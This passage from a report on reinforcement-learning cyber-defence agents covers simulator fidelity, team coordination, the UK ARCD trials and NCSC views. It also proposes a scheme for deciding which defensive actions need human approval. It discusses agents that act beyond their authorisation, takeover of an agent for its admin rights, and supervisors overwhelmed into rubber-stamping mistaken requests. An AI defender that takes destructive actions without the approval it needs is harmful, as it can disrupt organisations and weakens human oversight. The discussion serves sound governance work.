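where Δ is the number of seconds to which γ applies. If γ is 0.99 per minute, a three-minute action reduces the weight of everything after it to 0.970, and a ten-second action reduces it to 0.998.

CAGE 4 gives each action a fixed duration, but on a live network, restoring one machine might take four minutes and another forty. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulators with variable durations, delayed effects and overlapping actions. Their example of good practice is R3ACE, a simulator that runs in continuous time and moves from event to event. Two of them helped build it, and they acknowledge that it has so far been demonstrated only on a very small problem. An agent that decides whenever an alert arrives can respond sooner than one that waits for the next step, but an attacker could keep the agent busy by causing a stream of alerts.

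Fixed-length episodes can also be too short. If a CAGE 4 step represented a minute, an episode would last a little over eight hours. Skilled intruders may keep their access for months or years before they use it, so an agent trained on such episodes would never learn the value of removing a quiet intruder. Hicks and colleagues therefore ask designers to justify fixed-length episodes and to consider tasks with no end.

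### From a problem statement to a realistic test

Hicks and colleagues recommend writing down the defence problem before building anything. The description covers the network, what the organisation needs from it, which assets matter most, what the attacker wants and can do, and what the defenders are able and allowed to do. It also states the criteria for success and lists what is uncertain, such as how the network may change and how often the defender will misclassify malware.

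The designer then reduces this to a minimum viable problem, the smallest version that still contains the same decision. For a company that wants to protect its payroll server from intruders with stolen passwords, a first version might have two zones with three machines each, one attacker and a few employees. The agent chooses between cutting off the server and looking for more evidence. This version has to include employees, because otherwise cutting off the server would harm nobody and the decision would be trivial.

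Designers must next choose between simulation, emulation with real software on virtual machines, and a mixture of the two. Simulation is faster, but Hicks and colleagues say designers must check it against something more realistic, because they may have misunderstood the problem. This means comparing what the agent observes, which actions are possible, how the network changes and what reward follows. Hicks and colleagues cite NASimEmu, a simulator and emulator with a shared interface, as a good example.

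Suppose Remove works 90 per cent of the time in the simulator. The designer runs it 20 times on the emulated network, and it works 12 times. If the true rate were 90 per cent, 12 or fewer successes would occur in only about one in 2,400 such tests. The designer should correct the simulator and retrain the agent, which may now choose Restore instead. Once the small simulator matches the emulated network, the designer can add machines, users and more varied attackers, and repeat the check as the problem grows.

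Hicks and colleagues are wary of custom simulators between the two extremes, because these can be complicated without behaving like a real network. Their procedure seems sensible, but it is based on the workshop participants' experience. Hicks and colleagues do not report an experiment showing that agents built this way transfer better than others.

### What a team adds

This guidance is for single agents, and Hicks and colleagues leave its extension to teams for future work.

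A team is harder than a single agent both to train and to run on a live network. In the Dec-POMDP, all agents choose their actions at the same step, but on a live network they decide at different times, using information of different ages. One agent might cut off a server because another agent reported an intrusion there, even though that agent has since removed the intruder and its message reporting the removal has not yet arrived. Testers can look for such mistakes by delaying messages between agents on an emulated network.

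Five agents also have ten links between them, which gives 1,024 possible combinations of working and failed links. An administrator who updates the agents one at a time will temporarily run a mixture of old and new policies. There are 32 possible combinations of old and new policies, and 30 of them are mixtures of agents that never trained together. Testers can try all 32, but they will probably have to test only the most likely link failures.

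### Trials on representative networks

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), funded by the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, has tried to take learned defenders through these stages. According to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, the consultancy Frazer-Nash leads agent development, while QinetiQ, a defence company, provides the environments and evaluates the agents.

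According to Hicks and colleagues, the programme developed four environments of increasing realism. Yawning Titan is an abstract simulator, and PrimAITE is a more detailed one. Imaginary Yak runs on containers and virtual machines, and PalisAIDE runs on virtual machines and physical hardware.

QinetiQ describes a project in which three companies trained agents in PrimAITE to defend a military communication network. The scenario included two types of attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives. QinetiQ then tested the best agent in PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Short, report that the transfer had some success but required a lot of engineering. They do not say how much performance the agent lost in the transfer. QinetiQ's evaluators were independent of the companies that trained the agents, but the environments they used came from QinetiQ's side of the programme.

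Another ARCD environment, CAESAR, reduces the modelling gap for actions by training agents to choose among commands that exist outside the simulator. Its blue agents act through Elastic's security software, which runs on each machine, and its red agents use Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for imitating attacks (Frazer-Nash, 2024).

In the most concrete trial, an agent called VIRA learned in a simulator and then defended a physical testbed of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops against a real attack. The programme published VIRA's responses to three stages of the attack. When the attacker set up a channel to control a machine, VIRA dismissed an alert and then blocked the connection from that machine to its target. When the same machine scanned the network, VIRA imposed a wider block. When the attacker tried to guess passwords, VIRA again dismissed an alert before blocking the connection.

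The developers judged all three responses suitable and comparable to a human defender's. They did not report how many times they repeated the trial, how quickly VIRA acted, how often it blocked harmless traffic or how much work the blocks interrupted. The trial shows that a learned policy can run outside a simulator and stop parts of a real attack, but not how reliably it can do so.

In 2024 the largest network the programme had successfully defended had about 20 machines, fewer than the smallest network CAGE 4 can generate for its five agents. One project simulated a ship's control system and found that its team of agents won more than 95 per cent of the time when it received only 75 per cent of the alerts. The team could also learn to win when half of its actions failed. Single agents rarely won, but this is hard to interpret without knowing whether they had the same information and number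 of actions. The project planned to move to real ship equipment. Frazer-Nash (2025) claimed a "world-first demonstration" on a representative military industrial control system, which may be the same project.

The programme also seems to have become less ambitious. Frazer-Nash's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2023) presents "Full Auto" defence as an aspiration, while a Frazer-Nash newsletter (2025) describes several results as ready to support human defenders.

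### Whether any learned defender is in production

Rice and colleagues know of no defender trained by reinforcement learning that is used in production, and they cite surveys that place the field at the research stage. They studied one benchmark and did not ask companies or armed forces what they use. Since either might keep such a system secret, the paper's account is good evidence that learned defenders are uncommon in production but weaker evidence that there are none.

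Among these trials, VIRA is the closest to a counterexample, but it ran on a testbed, where it could not interrupt business operations. Playbooks respond on live networks, but people wrote their rules. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre is exploring how to use frontier language models safely in government cyber defence. That would be a counterexample only if the models' responses came from reinforcement learning on defence tasks.

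### Why defenders cannot act as freely as attackers

Organisations may hold back mainly for reasons other than technical difficulty. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), offers another explanation in the post *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). He starts from a remark by the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

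Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises the argument. An automated attacker gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but a defender often gets no such signal. A failed attack may also do the attacker little harm, while a defender's mistake, such as a bad firewall rule, can break the systems being defended and stop a business as effectively as an intruder could. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so AI-enabled attacks will probably grow faster than automated defence.

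*Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats the NCSC's examples of what holds defenders back, such as finding a time to install patches, or getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. Giving the agents a better policy does not remove these obstacles.

The argument about live systems is convincing, and it fits the results of Balassone and colleagues' contests, where more than half of the defenders that patched a flaw lost points for availability. The forecast is less certain. Martin notes that software makers have issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody has yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

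Attackers face constraints too. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, points out in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders* that an attacker whose agent scans the wrong target may be arrested, while an engineer whose agent breaks a firewall faces at worst discipline or a lawsuit. The risk of arrest matters less to a state-backed group that its own government protects.

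The NCSC is planning a national autonomous defence system called Cyber Shield, with red agents that look for weaknesses and blue agents that defend against them. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention, and The Record reports that the organisations that own the systems would control the agents. Chismon thinks such agents are not yet ready for organisations to rely on.

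For now, he recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports for analysts. The NCSC's framework has five criteria for judging an action: how many systems it affects (reach), how much harm it could do (impact), how important those systems are (criticality), whether people can foresee the result (predictability) and whether they can undo it (reversibility).

Predictability is the hardest to establish. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon wants research on how to prove that an action thought to be low-risk really is. For example, AI might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route its clients use, but a month of logs would miss a program that connects once a quarter. He also suggests examining the software itself to find every network call it could make, including rare ones.

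### Which actions need approval

An organisation can require a person to approve each action, authorise certain actions in advance, or let the agents decide everything. Suppose an agent believes with probability p that a machine is compromised. Acting at once costs C points if it is wrong. Waiting for a person costs L points in extra damage if it is right. If the person always decides correctly, the agent should act without waiting when

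p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the agent loses 100 points for the delay, 10 for cutting off a healthy laptop, because someone can soon reconnect it, and 2,000 for wiping a healthy database server. The thresholds are then 9 per cent for the laptop and 95 per cent for the server. In the earlier alert example, one alert made a compromise 8 per cent likely and two made it 89 per cent likely. After two alerts, the agent should therefore cut off the laptop immediately but ask before wiping the server.

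If a faster attack raised the penalty for delay to 1,000 points, the server's threshold would fall to 67 per cent, and two alerts would justify wiping it without approval. A better option may be to give the agent a milder action, such as briefly blocking the server's outside connections, which limits the damage while a person decides.

Approval also takes people's time. KEEP orders a Restore about every six and a half steps in CAGE 4, and Rice and colleagues found red on fewer than half of the machines it restored. If each step lasted a minute, a supervisor would receive about nine requests an hour, day and night, most of them mistaken. Many people would soon approve the requests without checking them.

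The table applies the NCSC's criteria to particular actions. The last column is a judgement, not the NCSC's advice, and an organisation with different priorities might reasonably change it.

| Action | Harm if mistaken | Can people undo it? | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise alerts or analyse a machine | May mislead an analyst | Little to undo | Full autonomy |
| Place a decoy | Uses some capacity | Yes, easily | Full autonomy |
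| Block one connection for ten minutes | One task fails | The block expires | Authorised in advance |
| Cut off a laptop or suspend one account | One person cannot work | Yes, in minutes | Authorised in advance, up to a fixed number |
| Restore a laptop | Destroys recent files and evidence | Only from a copy | Authorised in advance if the agent first copies the disk |
| Seal off a zone | Interrupts many people's work | Yes, but lost work stays lost | Authorised in advance for named emergencies, otherwise a person |
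| Restore a critical server | May stop the organisation | Perhaps, after hours of work | A person |
| Replace central administrator passwords | May lock out staff and services | Slowly | A person |

Krell recommends the middle course, with approved classes of low-risk, reversible actions, a clear owner for each system and a tested way to undo every change. Testing matters because an agent that cuts off a machine may also cut the connection the agent needs to reconnect that machine. A time limit on each block solves this problem, but an intruder can wait for the block to expire.

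A team needs a limit on its combined actions, such as ten machines out of service at once, as well as limits on each agent. Even if each closure is permissible, five agents that each close one route to headquarters could together isolate it. The agents cannot keep a shared count when the links between them fail, so each might receive a fixed share of two machines. An agent that faces a large outbreak would then reach its limit while the others left their shares unused.

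Permission to act also gives an intruder a reason to take over an agent. An agent that can restore machines needs administrative rights, and anyone who controls it can use those rights to wipe the machines. According to DIGIT, the NCSC's interim advice for AI agents, published in August 2026, is to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should examine what could go wrong with the agent's prompts, tools and network access, and should not rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. A team can limit the damage from a compromised agent if each agent's rights cover only its own zone.

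The agents' advance authorisation should probably cover only the organisation's own systems. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* warns that automated blocking, rerouting or deception can have effects in other countries, and that existing rules on responsibility assume that a human intended such acts.

Letting agents take the more dangerous actions without human approval is easiest to justify when they cannot reach a human, as on the vehicle without a radio link that Kott and colleagues describe. Even then, commanders can decide before departure which systems the agents may shut down.

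An organisation can introduce a team gradually, first letting the agents receive live data and record the actions they would take, without taking them. This shows how often they would interrupt healthy machines, but not what effect their actions would have. If an agent proposes disconnecting a laptop and nobody does it, all later data comes from a network where the laptop is still connected. Dudman and Bull, who have tested TERLA only in CAGE 4, suggest a trial on an emulated network with a real intrusion detection system, in which the agent advises the people who make the decisions.

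Dudman and Bull also note that a trained agent receives no reward once it is in operation. Staff therefore cannot use a falling score as a warning that the network or the attackers have changed. They can count interrupted services and cancelled blocks, but these figures do not include intruders that the team never noticed. Authorised testers can fill part of this gap by attacking the live network at intervals and recording which machines they controlled and when. Staff can then compare this record with what the agents did.
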